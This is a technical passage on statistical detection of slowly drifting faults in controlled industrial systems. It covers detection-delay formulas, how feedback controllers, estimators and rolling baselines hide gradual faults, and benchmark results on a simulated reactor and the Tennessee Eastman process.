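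*Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, 1991) also covers charts that test single readings (Shewhart charts), with and without extra rules about runs of readings. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules* lists their run lengths. With a false alarm every 465 samples on average, the plain chart took an average of 96 samples to detect a drift of 0.01 standard deviations per sample. Adding a rule about four out of five successive readings reduced this to 73, and an EWMA chart took 54. At a drift of one standard deviation per sample, the plain chart took 3.35 samples and the same EWMA chart took 3.58, so using past readings no longer helped.

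### What the cube root assumes

Liang and colleagues assume that healthy readings are independent and come from a known distribution that doesn't change over time. These assumptions matter more for a slow drift than for a sudden fault, because the test has to accumulate very small deviations over a long period.

In practice engineers estimate the healthy mean from data. An estimate from 100 readings is typically off by 0.1 standard deviations. Suppose it is too low by that amount, and a CUSUM designed to detect a bias of 0.2 standard deviations has its threshold set for one false alarm per million samples. The error cancels the negative average score that normally keeps the total near zero, so the monitor raises a false alarm about every 2,500 samples. With 10,000 baseline readings, the typical error is 0.01 standard deviations, and the interval between false alarms falls only to about 460,000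 samples.

Methods that keep updating their baseline estimate during operation include the drift in that estimate, and Browne (2022), in *A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change*, warns that they may then detect a slow change late or miss it entirely.

Even short-lived correlation between readings lengthens the detection delay. If each healthy reading keeps half of the previous reading's deviation, long averages have three times the variance they would have with independent noise. The delay is proportional to the cube root of this variance, so it rises from 440 samples to about 630. Correlation that lasts as long as the drift is a much more serious problem, and it may affect measured delays, such as those for satellite ranging errors.

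### A healthy residual that wanders

Suppose the healthy residual follows a random walk. At every sample it changes by a random amount with standard deviation q, with no tendency to return to earlier values. A fault then adds a steady drift of c per sample. The detection delay can be derived simply from the step formula.

Since a random walk can end up anywhere, the level of the residual says little about whether the machine is faulty. The useful information is in the changes from one reading to the next. On a healthy machine these changes average zero, and after the fault they average c. The growing fault has become a constant step of size c in noise of size q, so the evidence per sample is

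c²/(2q²)

It doesn't increase as the drift continues. Measurement noise on top of the random walk can only reduce the evidence, so this is an upper limit. The step formula then gives a delay of at least about

2q²·|log α|/c²

With a drift of 0.001, a random step of 0.01 and one false alarm per million samples, the detection delay is about 2,800 samples. This is more than six times the delay in the earlier example, even though the random step is only a hundredth of the measurement noise in that example.

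Cao and colleagues advise against using the differences between successive readings when the noise is independent. Differencing doubles the noise variance, and in simulated aircraft-engine data it made a visible trend almost disappear. In a random walk, however, the differences contain all the information about the drift.

Most real wander is bounded. Room temperature, for example, changes from day to day but doesn't move ever further from its average. Bounded wander gives delays between the two extremes. In one case in the table, the residual keeps 99.9% of its previous deviation at each sample and adds a random step of 0.01. Old deviations fade over about 1,000 samples, and the residual usually stays within about 0.4 of its average.

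| Drift per sample | Independent noise of 1 | Wander that fades | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 440 | 1,100 | 2,800 |
| 0.0001 | 2,000 | 8,400 | 276,000 |
| Increase in delay | 4.6 times | 7.6 times | 100 times |

At this false-alarm rate, the drift can be detected once it is about five times as large as the random walk's typical movement. The drift grows in proportion to time, while a random walk typically grows with the square root of time, so a drift that is ten times slower takes 100 times as long to reach that ratio.

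These figures again come from a formula for extremely rare false alarms. The random walk allows a more accurate calculation because its continuous version is a standard problem. *Exact Distribution of the Generalized Shiryaev-Roberts Stopping Time* (2016) describes it as Brownian motion that acquires a constant drift at an unknown moment. The earlier formula for average delay applies with μ equal to c/q, and reversing the sign of h gives the average time to a false alarm. For one false alarm per million samples, the delays are about 1,500 samples for the faster drift and 61,000 for the slower one. The increase is therefore 40 times rather than 100, which is still far more than with independent noise. At one reading per hour, detecting the slower drift would take about 12 weeks in independent noise and seven years in the random walk.

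A real residual usually contains both measurement noise and a random walk. Removing either one could only make detection easier, so the delay is at least as long as the longer of the delays each would cause alone. By the simple formulas, measurement noise causes the longer delay in this example for drifts faster than about 0.004 per sample, and the random walk does for slower drifts. A test on rapid drifts could therefore lead an engineer to overestimate how well the same monitor will detect slow ones.

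Quality engineers face the same difficulty in manufacturing. In *Windowed Mean Drift Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, Louw, Malela-Majika and colleagues (2026) use a standard model that is equivalent to a random walk plus measurement noise when successive readings are positively related. They note that EWMA charts designed for independent readings often raise too many false alarms on such data, or miss real drifts that the correlation hides. Their chart compares each reading with a forecast from recent readings, so its alarm limits move with the process. This allows for harmless wander, but it probably also makes the chart less sensitive to a slow fault, because the forecast follows the fault too. The study concentrates on moderate and large shifts.

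### When many distributions count as healthy

Engineers may not be able to describe healthy behaviour with a single distribution or a particular kind of wander. In *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, Ram and Ramdas (2026) allow a class of healthy distributions and require the false-alarm limit to hold for all of them. They give sensor drift as an example. They prove that the shortest possible delay is then about |log α| divided by the divergence between the faulty distribution and the nearest member of the healthy class. As before, this applies in the limit of very rare false alarms.

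They also construct a test that achieves this delay for readings between 0 and 1, where a machine counts as healthy if its mean is no higher than some value m. The test works like a series of bets. It multiplies a stake by

1 + λ(x/m − 1)

after each reading x, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bet. If the mean is at or below m, the stake doesn't grow on average. If the mean is above m, a suitable λ makes the stake grow steadily. Because nobody knows the best λ or the time of onset, the test combines bets with many values of λ and every possible starting time. It raises an alarm when their weighted total reaches 1/α.

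Suppose a mean of up to 0.5 counts as healthy. If the mean rises to 0.6, the divergence from the nearest healthy distribution is at least 0.02, so the detection delay at one false alarm per million samples is at most about 690 samples. If the mean rises only to 0.51, the delay is at most about 69,000 samples. A rise from 0.3 to 0.5 gives this test no evidence of a fault, because the new distribution is also in the healthy class.

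The theorem describes a switch between two fixed distributions, so it doesn't fully cover gradual drift. If the healthy mean is unknown but constant, a steady rise from 0.3 to 0.5 is evidence of a change, much as a record of the starting gain revealed wear in the motor. But if the healthy mean can move freely below 0.5, the same rise can also occur in a healthy system, and any test that counts it as a fault will sometimes raise false alarms.

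The same reasoning applies to a residual with Gaussian noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the healthy level may move anywhere up to 0.5. A drift of 0.001 per sample that starts from zero takes 500 samples to leave the healthy range. Only the part of the drift beyond 0.5 counts as evidence of a fault, so detection takes about another 440 samples, for a total of about 940. A drift ten times slower stays inside the range for 5,000 samples and takes about 2,000 more to detect, for a total of about 7,000. For very slow drifts, nearly all of the delay is time inside the healthy range, which better statistics can't shorten.

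## How controllers, estimators and updated baselines absorb a slow fault

The detection delays calculated so far assume that the whole fault reaches the residual. Often only part of it does, because a controller, an estimator or the monitor's own baseline adjusts to the fault as it grows. This adjustment absorbs much more of a slow fault than of a sudden one. The part left in the residual depends on how fast the fault is growing and hardly at all on how large it has become.

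### A heater that slowly weakens

Suppose an electric oven should stay 200 °C above its surroundings, but every month its heater loses 1% of its gain, the heat it delivers per unit of command. An integral controller makes up for the lost heat because it keeps changing its command until the temperature is on target.

Suppose an error of 1 °C makes this controller raise the command by 1% of its normal level every minute. The command has to rise by about 1% a month to offset the wear. A month has about 43,000 minutes, so an error of about 0.00002 °C is enough to keep the command rising at that rate, and ordinary temperature noise would hide an error that small.

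After a year the command is at 113% of normal and the temperature record still looks normal. If the command can't go above 125%, the controller reaches its limit when the gain has fallen to 80%, which takes about 22 months. The temperature then starts to fall by 2 °C a month. An operator who watched only the temperature would probably conclude that the heater had just begun to fail.

The fault may also look intermittent at first. A cold day or a heavy load that requires 10% more heat would push the command to its limit in less than 13 months, and the temperature would recover as soon as the load fell. If the heater had lost 20% of its gain all at once, the oven would have cooled noticeably before the controller compensated.

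Gradual wear shows up in the command. After a year, the command is 113%. Given that command, a model of the healthy oven predicts a temperature 226 °C above the surroundings. The measured difference is 200 °C, so the residual is −26 °C. Feedback therefore hides the fault from a monitor that only checks whether the temperature is on target, but not from one that compares the temperature with the command.

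*A Note on Statistical Monitoring of Engineering Controlled Processes* (2001) likewise notes that factory control charts of the output alone may be insufficient, because control action can compensate for changes in the process. It also describes charts of the control action. *On monitoring industrial processes under feedback control* (2020) examines how steps and ramps affect both the output and the control action under common types of controller. *ToMFIR-based Detection and Estimation for Incipient Actuator Faults*, by Wu, Jiang and colleagues, combines a residual from the controller with one from the output.

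But the command also varies in normal operation. If weather and load move it by up to 10%, the heater has to wear for nine or ten months before the command leaves its usual range.

Some sensor faults are also harder to detect from control effort. In the earlier furnace example, the thermocouple read 2.7 °C low at 1,200 °C, so the controller would keep the furnace about 2.7 °C too hot. If heat loss is proportional to the temperature difference from the surroundings, this takes only about 0.2% more heat.

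Wear can also change how quickly the system recovers from disturbances. In a simple integral loop, recovery speed is proportional to the heater's gain, so a 20% loss of gain makes recovery take 25% longer. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) proposes monitoring changes of this general kind, using indicators of resilience to track shifts in the stability of the whole controlled system without trying to predict exactly when the system will become unstable.

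### Monitoring effort and error together

At the 2026 European conference of the Prognostics and Health Management Society, Baldo, Tamssaouet and colleagues presented *Monitoring Model Drift in Feedback-Controlled Systems via Efficacy and Efficiency Metrics*, which describes a method for monitoring control effort and tracking error together. The method divides the record into time windows and computes the sum of the squared control signal and a measure of the accumulated tracking error for each window.

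A straight line fitted to 100 seconds of healthy simulation predicts error from control effort and explains about 92% of the variation in error. The residual is the actual error minus the predicted error. If the controller uses more effort to achieve the same accuracy, the predicted error rises and the residual becomes negative.

The researchers then added a ramp to the measured output. In one simulation the ramp reached 10, more than five times the largest reference command. The tracking error barely changed, but the control signal clearly grew.

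With no ramp, the method detected no drift. With a ramp that reached 1, a CUSUM test detected the drift after about 40 seconds. A sequential probability ratio test, which accumulates evidence for either the healthy or the faulty condition, detected it after roughly 35 to 60 seconds. Both tests promptly detected a ramp that reached 3. In these runs the drift changed the line's intercept but left its slope almost the same, so the system needed more effort for any given accuracy.

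These results come from one simulated linear system, and the detection runs used ramps without the growing noise included in other simulations. The ramp was large compared with the reference command, which helps explain why the effort rose so clearly. The ramp entered at the output measurement, so it resembled the furnace's drifting thermocouple more than a worn actuator.

The method also depends on varied operation. Baldo and colleagues changed the reference every 0.05 seconds so that the system never settled. In a long steady state, the pairs of effort and error would cluster around a single point, making the slope hard to estimate. An oven that holds one temperature for months would have this problem, although an engineer could still chart its command. Baldo and colleagues plan to study how the method performs under different operating regimes and with retuned controllers.

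### Estimators that learn the fault

Many monitors use an estimator that keeps correcting an unknown quantity as new data arrive. A simple version estimates a sensor's bias. At each sample it subtracts the current estimate b̂ from the reading y, then adds a fraction ℓ of the remainder to the estimate:

r(t) = y(t) − b̂(t)

b̂(t+1) = b̂(t) + ℓ·r(t)

The fraction ℓ is the estimator's gain. A Kalman filter, the standard estimator for systems with random noise, settles into this form when it tracks a single slowly wandering bias.

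Suppose the true bias grows by c per sample. Once the estimate is growing at the same rate, the correction ℓ·r must equal c, so the average residual is

r = c/ℓ

With a gain of 0.05 and the earlier drift of 0.001 per sample, the average residual settles at 0.02. After 10,000 samples, the bias is ten times the standard deviation of the noise, but the average residual is still 0.02.

Unlike a slow fault, a sudden bias first appears in the residual at its full size, then shrinks by 5% per sample and falls by half in about 14 samples. A monitor would almost certainly detect a step of 10 on the first reading. A step of 1 is harder to detect because it fades before much evidence accumulates. Its total divergence is about 5, compared with the 13.8 needed on average for detection at one false alarm per million samples.

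The estimator can delay detection of the drift from 440 samples to about 22,000, by which time the bias is about 22 times the noise. The 440 comes from the cube-root formula, and the 22,000 comes from the earlier formula for a CUSUM's average delay, with a steady residual of 0.02 and one false alarm per million samples.

The estimator may still be well designed. A gain of 0.05 is optimal if the healthy bias follows a random walk with steps of about 0.05 noise standard deviations. In that case the long delay comes from the wandering bias, as in the earlier random-walk example. If the healthy bias is constant, the estimator allows for changes that never occur in a healthy machine, and a monitor that tests only the residual will detect a slow fault much later than necessary.

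The estimate contains the missing evidence, since it follows the true bias with a lag of only 20 samples. If the bias in a healthy system stays at zero, noise gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.16. The drifting estimate crosses a threshold of 0.8, five times that standard deviation, after about 820 samples.

A filter that estimates both the bias and its rate of change can absorb even a steady ramp, which eventually leaves no average residual. Filters in satellite and inertial navigation can similarly follow a slowly growing error.

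### Faults that leave only a pulse

Control engineers describe this difference using strong and weak detectability. In 1994, Chen and Patton defined detectability and strong detectability as properties of a residual generator, the calculation that turns commands and measurements into a residual, while Nyberg's *Criterions for Detectability and Strong Detectability of Faults in Linear Systems* defines them as properties of the system. A fault is detectable if some residual responds to it but not to the command or any modelled disturbance. It is strongly detectable if a stable residual generator can also produce a lasting residual for a constant fault. A fault that is detectable but not strongly detectable is called weakly detectable, and if it is constant, it produces only a short pulse in the residual.

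With the bias estimator, the average residual under a constant bias eventually falls to zero, so this residual shows the fault only weakly. A different residual, such as the reading minus a fixed healthy value, would show it strongly. If the fault is weakly detectable in the system itself, no stable linear residual generator whose output is unaffected by commands and disturbances can produce a lasting residual.

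One of Nyberg's examples has two outputs that respond identically to the command and to a disturbance. Subtracting one output from the other cancels both effects, and any other valid residual is a filtered version of this difference. A fault f contributes

r(s) = s/(s + 3) · f(s)

to the difference, where s is the variable that control engineers use to describe how a system responds at different frequencies. Setting s to zero gives the response to a constant fault, which is zero here. A step fault of size 1 produces a difference of 1 that falls to about 5% of its initial value after one second. Both outputs are still wrong at that point, but by the same amount.

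A ramp that grows by c per second leaves a lasting difference of c/3, so the residual depends on the fault's rate of growth, as it does with the bias estimator. For a slow drift, c/3 can be far smaller than the noise even after the fault has become large.

Nyberg notes that faults are often weakly detectable in systems with an integrator, a part that accumulates its input over time. But this example has no integrator, and some systems with integrators have strongly detectable faults. Engineers therefore have to check the combination of fault, disturbances and sensors.

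### Baselines that follow the machine

A monitor can also absorb a fault by updating its definition of normal. Suppose it subtracts the average of recent readings from each new one, and those readings are L samples old on average. If the signal drifts by c per sample, this average lags the current value by cL. The residual therefore settles at

r = cL

For the average of the last N samples, L is about N/2. For an exponentially weighted average that gives the newest reading a weight of ℓ, L is 1/ℓ, so the residual is again c/ℓ. In this simple case, the bias estimator and the rolling baseline are the same calculation.

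The CUSUM can be rewritten with a fixed allowance k, called the slack, and the noise standard deviation σ:

W_n = max(W_{n−1} + r_n/σ − k, 0)

Under a steady drift, the total changes by cL/σ − k per sample on average, apart from the resets to zero. It therefore has no tendency to climb if

c < kσ/L

The table uses the slack of 0.25 from the earlier CUSUM for a bias of 0.5. It compares baselines of different ages, with a noise standard deviation of 1.

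| Average age of baseline data, in samples | Residual left by a drift of 0.001 per sample | Drift per sample below which the total doesn't tend to climb |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.0125 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00025 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.000025 |

If a machine's baseline covers the previous 60 days, the baseline data are 30 days old on average. With the same slack, the CUSUM does not rise steadily when the drift is slower than about three noise standard deviations per year. A fault that slow could keep growing for the life of the machine.

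The monitor may still raise an alarm by chance. With an average baseline age of 100 samples, a drift of 0.001 per sample uses 0.1 of the 0.25 slack. A CUSUM that normally raises one false alarm per million samples would then raise an alarm about every 25,000 samples, ignoring errors in the baseline itself. But the alarms wouldn't become more frequent as the fault grew.

Reducing the slack helps only up to a point. If the slack is too small, errors in the baseline average cause frequent false alarms, as in the earlier example of a mean estimated from 100 readings.

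Some monitors also update the standard deviation, which creates another problem for thresholds on single readings. Once a steady ramp fills the whole window, it contributes cN/2 to the latest deviation and cN/√12 to the window's standard deviation. Even for a very steep ramp, the latest deviation is then only √3, or about 1.7, standard deviations. A monitor with a threshold of three standard deviations could detect a steep ramp soon after it starts, while most of the window is still healthy. If it doesn't, it is unlikely to detect the ramp later unless the ramp changes its rate.

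Retraining a dynamics model on recent data also creates a rolling baseline, but what the model absorbs depends on the training method as well as the age of the data.

### Why engineers update baselines

Harmless changes can make a fixed baseline unusable. Tveten and Stakkeland (2025), in *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, studied 45 electric motors on 15 ships, with 162 years of measurements in total. Their monitor predicts the temperature of the motor windings from variables such as power, speed and cooling-air temperature, then looks for unexpected heating. On several ships, maintenance had changed the cooling. In one case the residual shifted by about −7 °C and stayed there.

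They tested two ways of correcting for such shifts. One looks for a lasting change and then recalculates an offset, while the other continuously updates the offset with an exponentially weighted average. They added 1,000 simulated overheating faults to the data. They also reversed the direction of the real shifts to see what would happen if the motors ran warmer after maintenance.

| Shift after maintenance | Method | False alarms | Faults missed |
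|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer | No adjustment | 189 | 58 |
| Warmer | Adjustment after a detected shift | 10 | 95 |
| Warmer | Continuous adjustment | 4 | 95 |
| Cooler | No adjustment | 4 | 68 |
| Cooler | Adjustment after a detected shift | 9 | 30 |
| Cooler | Continuous adjustment | 4 | 30 |

When the motors ran warmer, adjustment removed nearly all the false alarms but missed more faults, because an unadjusted residual was already closer to the alarm threshold. When they ran cooler, adjustment cut the missed faults by more than half. It also reduced the median detection time from 82 to 73 minutes.

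This is good evidence for updating a baseline when faults develop much faster than harmless changes. The simulated faults heated a spot in the motor by 0.62 °C per minute, whereas Tveten and Stakkeland count a change as drift only if it lasts more than a day. They focused on sudden shifts and left more complicated drifts to future work.

A slow fault violates the assumption used to separate faults from ordinary model error. If a clogging cooler warmed the windings by 1 °C per month and the offset was estimated from data that was one week old on average, the residual would stay near 0.2 °C however hot the motor became.

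Wear is often an accepted part of operation. *BALLAST* (2026) describes a security system for industrial plants that checks actions against a digital twin, a simulation of the plant. The paper treats gradual loss of pump efficiency as expected and proposes updating the twin with recent logs, which it estimates would take two to four days. The experiments tested how an outdated twin affects the safety check, but not how the system's separate residual monitor behaves when the equipment actually degrades.

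### Keeping older evidence

Leaving the newest data out of the baseline can reduce absorption. Tveten and Stakkeland delay their adjustment, ideally for longer than the longest possible overheating event. *Process Monitoring Approach Using Fast Moving Window PCA* describes a similar delay for a method that models correlations among many process variables. The method checks each new observation against a model from N steps earlier.

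The delay adds directly to L. If a 60-day baseline ends 90 days ago, its data are 120 days old on average, and the slowest drift that makes the CUSUM climb falls from about 3 to 0.75 noise standard deviations per year. A slower fault still escapes detection. The drawback of the delay is that a harmless change can keep causing false alarms for at least three months.

A second, frozen baseline has no such limit because its average age keeps increasing. Suppose harmless ageing and seasonal changes can shift the residual by up to two noise standard deviations, and a fault adds a quarter of a standard deviation per month. Starting from zero, the residual leaves the harmless range after eight months. In the meantime, a rolling baseline with a tighter threshold could still detect faster faults.

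But a frozen baseline can also hide faults. After the maintenance that cooled the ship motor by 7 °C, a fault could have heated the motor by 7 °C before the residual rose above zero. Engineers therefore need to reset the baseline after such work, but resetting it on a worn machine builds the existing wear into the new baseline.

A fixed limit on the temperature itself avoids this problem. In Tveten and Stakkeland's tests, a limit of 130 °C caught all 1,000 faults, but typically only 15 minutes before the motor would have failed. The adjusted monitors typically gave 42 to 56 minutes' warning for the faults they detected. Such a limit would also eventually catch the slowly clogging cooler, as long as the sensor stayed accurate.

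Engineers can also limit how far a controller or baseline may adjust. California's rules for car diagnostics, in the 2024 text published by Justia, require a malfunction signal when adaptive fuel control has used up all the adjustment the manufacturer allows. The California Code of Regulations has a similar rule for engines with fuel-pressure control, which applies when the controller has used up its allowed adjustment and can't reach the desired pressure. The car rules also require the diagnostics to detect oxygen-sensor drift that secondary sensors correct, before the deterioration would push emissions over a set threshold.

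For the oven, an alarm set at the command's physical limit goes off after 22 months. One set at 110% of normal goes off after about nine and a half months, but a cold day could trigger it in a new oven. The car rules address such false alarms by letting manufacturers change the adjustment limits for conditions such as altitude. This check can't detect a fault that stays within the allowed adjustment. It can also miss two faults that offset each other, for example if one requires more fuel and the other less.

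A more direct approach is to monitor the adjusted parameters, as with the threshold on the bias estimate. Simon and Armstrong (2012) studied this for jet engines in *An Integrated Approach for Aircraft Engine Performance Estimation and Fault Diagnostics*. In the original design, a Kalman filter adjusts one engine model throughout the engine's life, while a second model serves as a baseline of recent performance. Monitoring the adjusted parameters could make the second model unnecessary.

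An engine has fewer sensors than unknown health parameters, such as the efficiency and flow capacity of each component, so the filter estimates a smaller set of tuning parameters, each a mixture of several health parameters. Simon and Armstrong found that converting these back into health parameters didn't identify faults reliably enough. Adding parameters for more types of fault also made the estimates of ordinary deterioration less accurate. Comparing the tuning parameters directly with known fault patterns worked at least as well as the usual comparison of sensor readings.

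Their study assumed that a monitor had already detected the fault, so it tested only how well the method identified the cause. The method looked for rapid changes from recently archived parameter values and treated gradual changes as normal deterioration. The original two-model design has the same limitation if its baseline is updated, and *Implementation of an Integrated On-Board Aircraft Engine Diagnostic Architecture* describes a baseline that follows long-term engine degradation. If a component lost 1% of its efficiency per year and the archived values were a month old, the comparison would show a change of only about 0.08%. Detecting the slow loss requires an older reference and a decision about how much total deterioration is acceptable.

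## Simulated chemical plants with injected slow faults

Nobody knows exactly when a drift began in a working plant, but in a simulation the experimenter sets the fault's starting time and growth rate, and so can calculate how large it was when a method detected it. Many of these tests simulate either a small stirred reactor, with faults that do grow slowly, or a whole plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, whose most notorious faults are not slow.

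### A reactor with fouling and a decaying catalyst

Pilario and Cao simulated a 150-litre tank in which a reaction gives off heat and a coolant jacket removes it. A controller holds the reactor temperature steady by varying the coolant flow between 10 and 200 litres per minute, so fouling shows up in the flow rather than the temperature. Every hour the simulation randomly changes the feed and the temperature of the incoming coolant. Each run lasts 20 hours, with one reading per minute, and the fault starts after 200 minutes.

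Besides the fouling described earlier, the faults include catalyst decay, which multiplies the reaction rate by exp(−0.0005t), with t in minutes. In other runs, one of seven sensors drifts, and temperature sensors do so by 0.05 K per minute. Pilario and Cao simulated each fault 250 times with different noise and disturbances.

Their index compares the state predicted from past data with the state seen in later data. From a healthy run, the method learns eight combinations of five minutes of readings that best predict matching combinations of the next five minutes of outputs. These combinations serve as estimates of the reactor's state. Each pair has a correlation σ, and the method scales both members to a healthy standard deviation of 1. The prediction error for a pair is

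d = z_later − σ·z_past

and the index is the sum of d²/(1 − σ²) over the eight pairs, where 1 − σ² is the healthy variance of d. Suppose σ is 0.9, the past estimate is 2 and the later one is 3. The predicted value is 1.8, the error is 1.2, and the pair adds 7.6 to the index. A healthy pair adds 1 on average.

Comparing two adjacent five-minute windows can reveal a slow fault even though the fault barely changes between them. If the fault shifts both estimates by the same amount Δ, the average error is only (1 − σ)Δ. With σ at 0.9, that is 0.23Δ in standard deviations of the error. This error grows with the fault because the method never updates σ or the healthy averages. A fault that changes how the outputs depend on the inputs can also shift the two estimates by different amounts, which leaves more of the shift in the error.

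Pilario and Cao compared their index with six others. DISSIM and RDTCSA measure changes in the statistics of a two-hour window. The two GCCA indices relate inputs to outputs. The conventional state index (T²) measures how far the estimated state is from its healthy average, and the conventional residual index (Q) measures the variation that the state doesn't capture. In the table, the first number is the average delay in hours before five consecutive alarms, and the second is the percentage of faulty samples below the threshold. The last row gives the percentage of healthy samples above the threshold.

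| Fault | DISSIM | RDTCSA | GCCA 1 | GCCA 2 | T² | Q | Past against later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst decay | 3.38 / 23.9 | 3.05 / 37.2 | 11.05 / 51.8 | 10.54 / 49.1 | 4.18 / 29.1 | 2.74 / 17.7 | 1.46 / 9.0 |
| Fouling | 5.77 / 48.1 | none / 82.6 | 9.47 / 60.1 | 2.95 / 16.8 | 4.82 / 30.3 | 2.63 / 16.5 | 1.59 / 10.0 |
| Both together | 3.21 / 21.5 | 3.36 / 36.3 | 8.33 / 46.0 | 2.93 / 16.5 | 3.39 / 22.6 | 2.42 / 15.0 | 1.54 / 9.7 |
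| Feed concentration sensor | none / 94.6 | 3.75 / 34.7 | 2.33 / 13.5 | 2.30 / 13.3 | 2.00 / 11.5 | 2.35 / 14.5 | 1.44 / 8.6 |
| Feed temperature sensor | none / 96.6 | 1.74 / 42.8 | 3.66 / 21.8 | 9.13 / 52.8 | 2.82 / 17.1 | 4.41 / 28.3 | 2.50 / 16.0 |
| Coolant inlet sensor | none / 96.7 | 3.12 / 58.9 | 8.73 / 51.6 | 3.07 / 17.5 | 3.90 / 23.3 | 2.90 / 18.1 | 2.19 / 13.9 |
| Reactor concentration sensor | none / 94.4 | 2.60 / 44.9 | 0.41 / 2.2 | 0.38 / 2.1 | 0.36 / 2.0 | 0.23 / 1.3 | 0.15 / 0.8 |
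| Reactor temperature sensor | none / 94.2 | none / 86.1 | 2.29 / 12.8 | 0.88 / 4.8 | 0.87 / 4.9 | 0.53 / 3.1 | 0.37 / 2.1 |
| Jacket temperature sensor | none / 93.0 | none / 76.7 | 6.62 / 37.8 | 0.80 / 4.4 | 1.48 / 8.5 | 0.80 / 4.6 | 0.53 / 3.1 |
| Coolant flow sensor | none / 94.8 | none / 87.4 | 10.51 / 62.1 | 4.35 / 24.7 | 5.22 / 31.7 | 3.38 / 21.1 | 2.37 / 15.0 |
| False alarms (%) | 0.8–1.4 | 4.0–5.7 | 0.04–0.09 | 0.08–0.14 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.5–0.7 | 0.6–1.1 |

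The new index had the shortest delay for nine of the ten faults. RDTCSA detected the tenth, a drifting feed temperature sensor, sooner, but then missed 43% of the faulty samples and raised far more false alarms.

Part of the new index's lead may come from a looser threshold. Pilario and Cao aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% with every index, but theirs had six to eleven times that rate. They trained it on a single healthy run. If that run had 1,200 readings like the others, only about one should have exceeded a 99.9% limit, which makes the limit hard to estimate. Most of the false alarms came when the inputs changed abruptly. The comparison with Q is fairer because its false-alarm rate was closer to the new index's, and the new index still detected catalyst decay in about half the time Q took.

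The fault laws give the size of each fault at the average delay.

| Fault | Size at the new index's alarm | Size at the slowest successful alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst decay | 4.3% of activity lost | 28% |
| Fouling | 9.1% of heat transfer lost | 43% |
| Both together | 4.5% and 8.8% | 22% and 39% |
| Feed concentration sensor | 0.086 mol/L | 0.225 mol/L |
| Feed temperature sensor | 7.5 K | 27 K |
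| Coolant inlet sensor | 6.6 K | 26 K |
| Reactor concentration sensor | 0.009 mol/L | 0.156 mol/L |
| Reactor temperature sensor | 1.1 K | 6.9 K |
| Jacket temperature sensor | 1.6 K | 20 K |
| Coolant flow sensor | 14 L/min | 63 L/min |

The feed, coolant inlet and reactor temperature sensors drifted at the same rate, but the reactor sensor's error was only about a sixth as large as the other two sensors' errors when the drift was detected. The feed and coolant temperatures change at random every hour, which probably hides part of the drift in their sensors.

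In one run with both fouling and catalyst decay, the new index detected the fault at minute 295, 13 hours before the reactor failed at minute 1,085. By then, the catalyst had lost about 36% of its activity and the jacket 59% of its heat transfer. The two faults had partly cancelled each other until the failure, because a weaker reaction produces less heat to remove.

### Testing whether the output still follows the input

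*Fault Detection and Monitoring using a Data-Driven Information-Based Strategy* (Ramírez, Silva and colleagues, 2024) treats fault detection in general as a search for a changed relation between input and output. The test is whether a machine now produces a different output from the same input, since a healthy machine may also receive unusual inputs.

They consider systems whose output is a function of the input plus noise that is independent of the input. If the model matches that function, the residual is only the noise. If the function changes, the residual generally depends on the input. For example, when the gain of the earlier motor falls from 100 to 96 rpm per volt, the residual is −8 rpm at 2 volts and −40 rpm at 10 volts.

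The method measures this dependence using mutual information, which is zero only when two quantities are independent. It needs no examples of faults and can monitor a model already in use. Ramírez and colleagues prove that the test's decision is eventually correct as samples accumulate. They tried it on synthetic systems and on N-CMAPSS, a set of realistic simulations of aircraft engines.

Small faults remain difficult to detect. Suppose the motor's voltage varies with a standard deviation of 2 volts and the speed readings have a noise of 20 rpm. If both are Gaussian, a loss of 4 rpm per volt gives a mutual information of 0.074 nats between the voltage and the residual, while a loss of 1 rpm per volt gives only 0.005. If the motor always runs at 10 volts, the mutual information is zero. It is also zero for a constant sensor offset, which shifts the average residual but doesn't make it depend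 on the voltage, so a monitor also needs to check the average. The theory assumes independent samples from a single distribution, but a drifting machine changes while the samples are collected.

### Tennessee Eastman faults 3, 9 and 15

The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, with 41 measured variables and 12 that the controllers can adjust. Researchers usually test their detection methods on 20 standard faults, and for years many left out faults 3, 9 and 15 because hardly any method could detect them.

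Fault 3 is a step change in the temperature of one feed stream, Fault 9 is random variation in the same temperature, and Fault 15 is a sticking valve in the condenser's cooling water. None of them starts near zero and grows, though papers often call them incipient. They are hard to detect because their effects are small and the plant's controllers compensate for much of them.

The benchmark includes a slow drift, fault 13, which changes the reaction kinetics. In *Autoencoder-assisted Feature Ensemble Net for Incipient Faults*, Gao, Wang and Chen (2024) tested principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that learns which variables normally move together. PCA flagged 97.5% of the faulty samples for fault 13, but only 5.7% for fault 3, 7.7% for fault 9 and 3.1% for fault 15. The slow drift had time to become large over the 100-hour fault, unlike the small step in fault 3.

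### Detection after days of waiting

In *Fault detection using CUSUM based techniques* (2010), Bin Shams, Budman and Duever detected faults 3, 9 and 15 by using cumulative sums to add up small deviations. A cumulative sum over all the variables together had failed, so they used their knowledge of the plant to choose one variable per fault. For fault 3 they monitored the reactor's cooling-water flow, because they expected the controller to change it to hold the temperature. Faults 9 and 15 mainly change how much a variable fluctuates, so for these they accumulated changes in spread instead of the average.

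The average delays were 127 hours for fault 3, 8.2 hours for fault 9 and 41 hours for fault 15. At one reading every three minutes, 127 hours is about 2,540 readings. The earlier formula gives a similar delay, 2,800 readings, for a step one tenth the size of the noise at one false alarm per million readings.

An operator wouldn't know which fault to look for. When Bin Shams and colleagues combined the three sums in one chart, the delays became 102, 276 and 90 hours. Fault 9 took more than 30 times as long to detect as it did with its own chart.

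Retuning the controller of the condenser's cooling water could speed up the detection of fault 15. But it also made the valve command more variable, so the plant would run less steadily and the valve could wear out.

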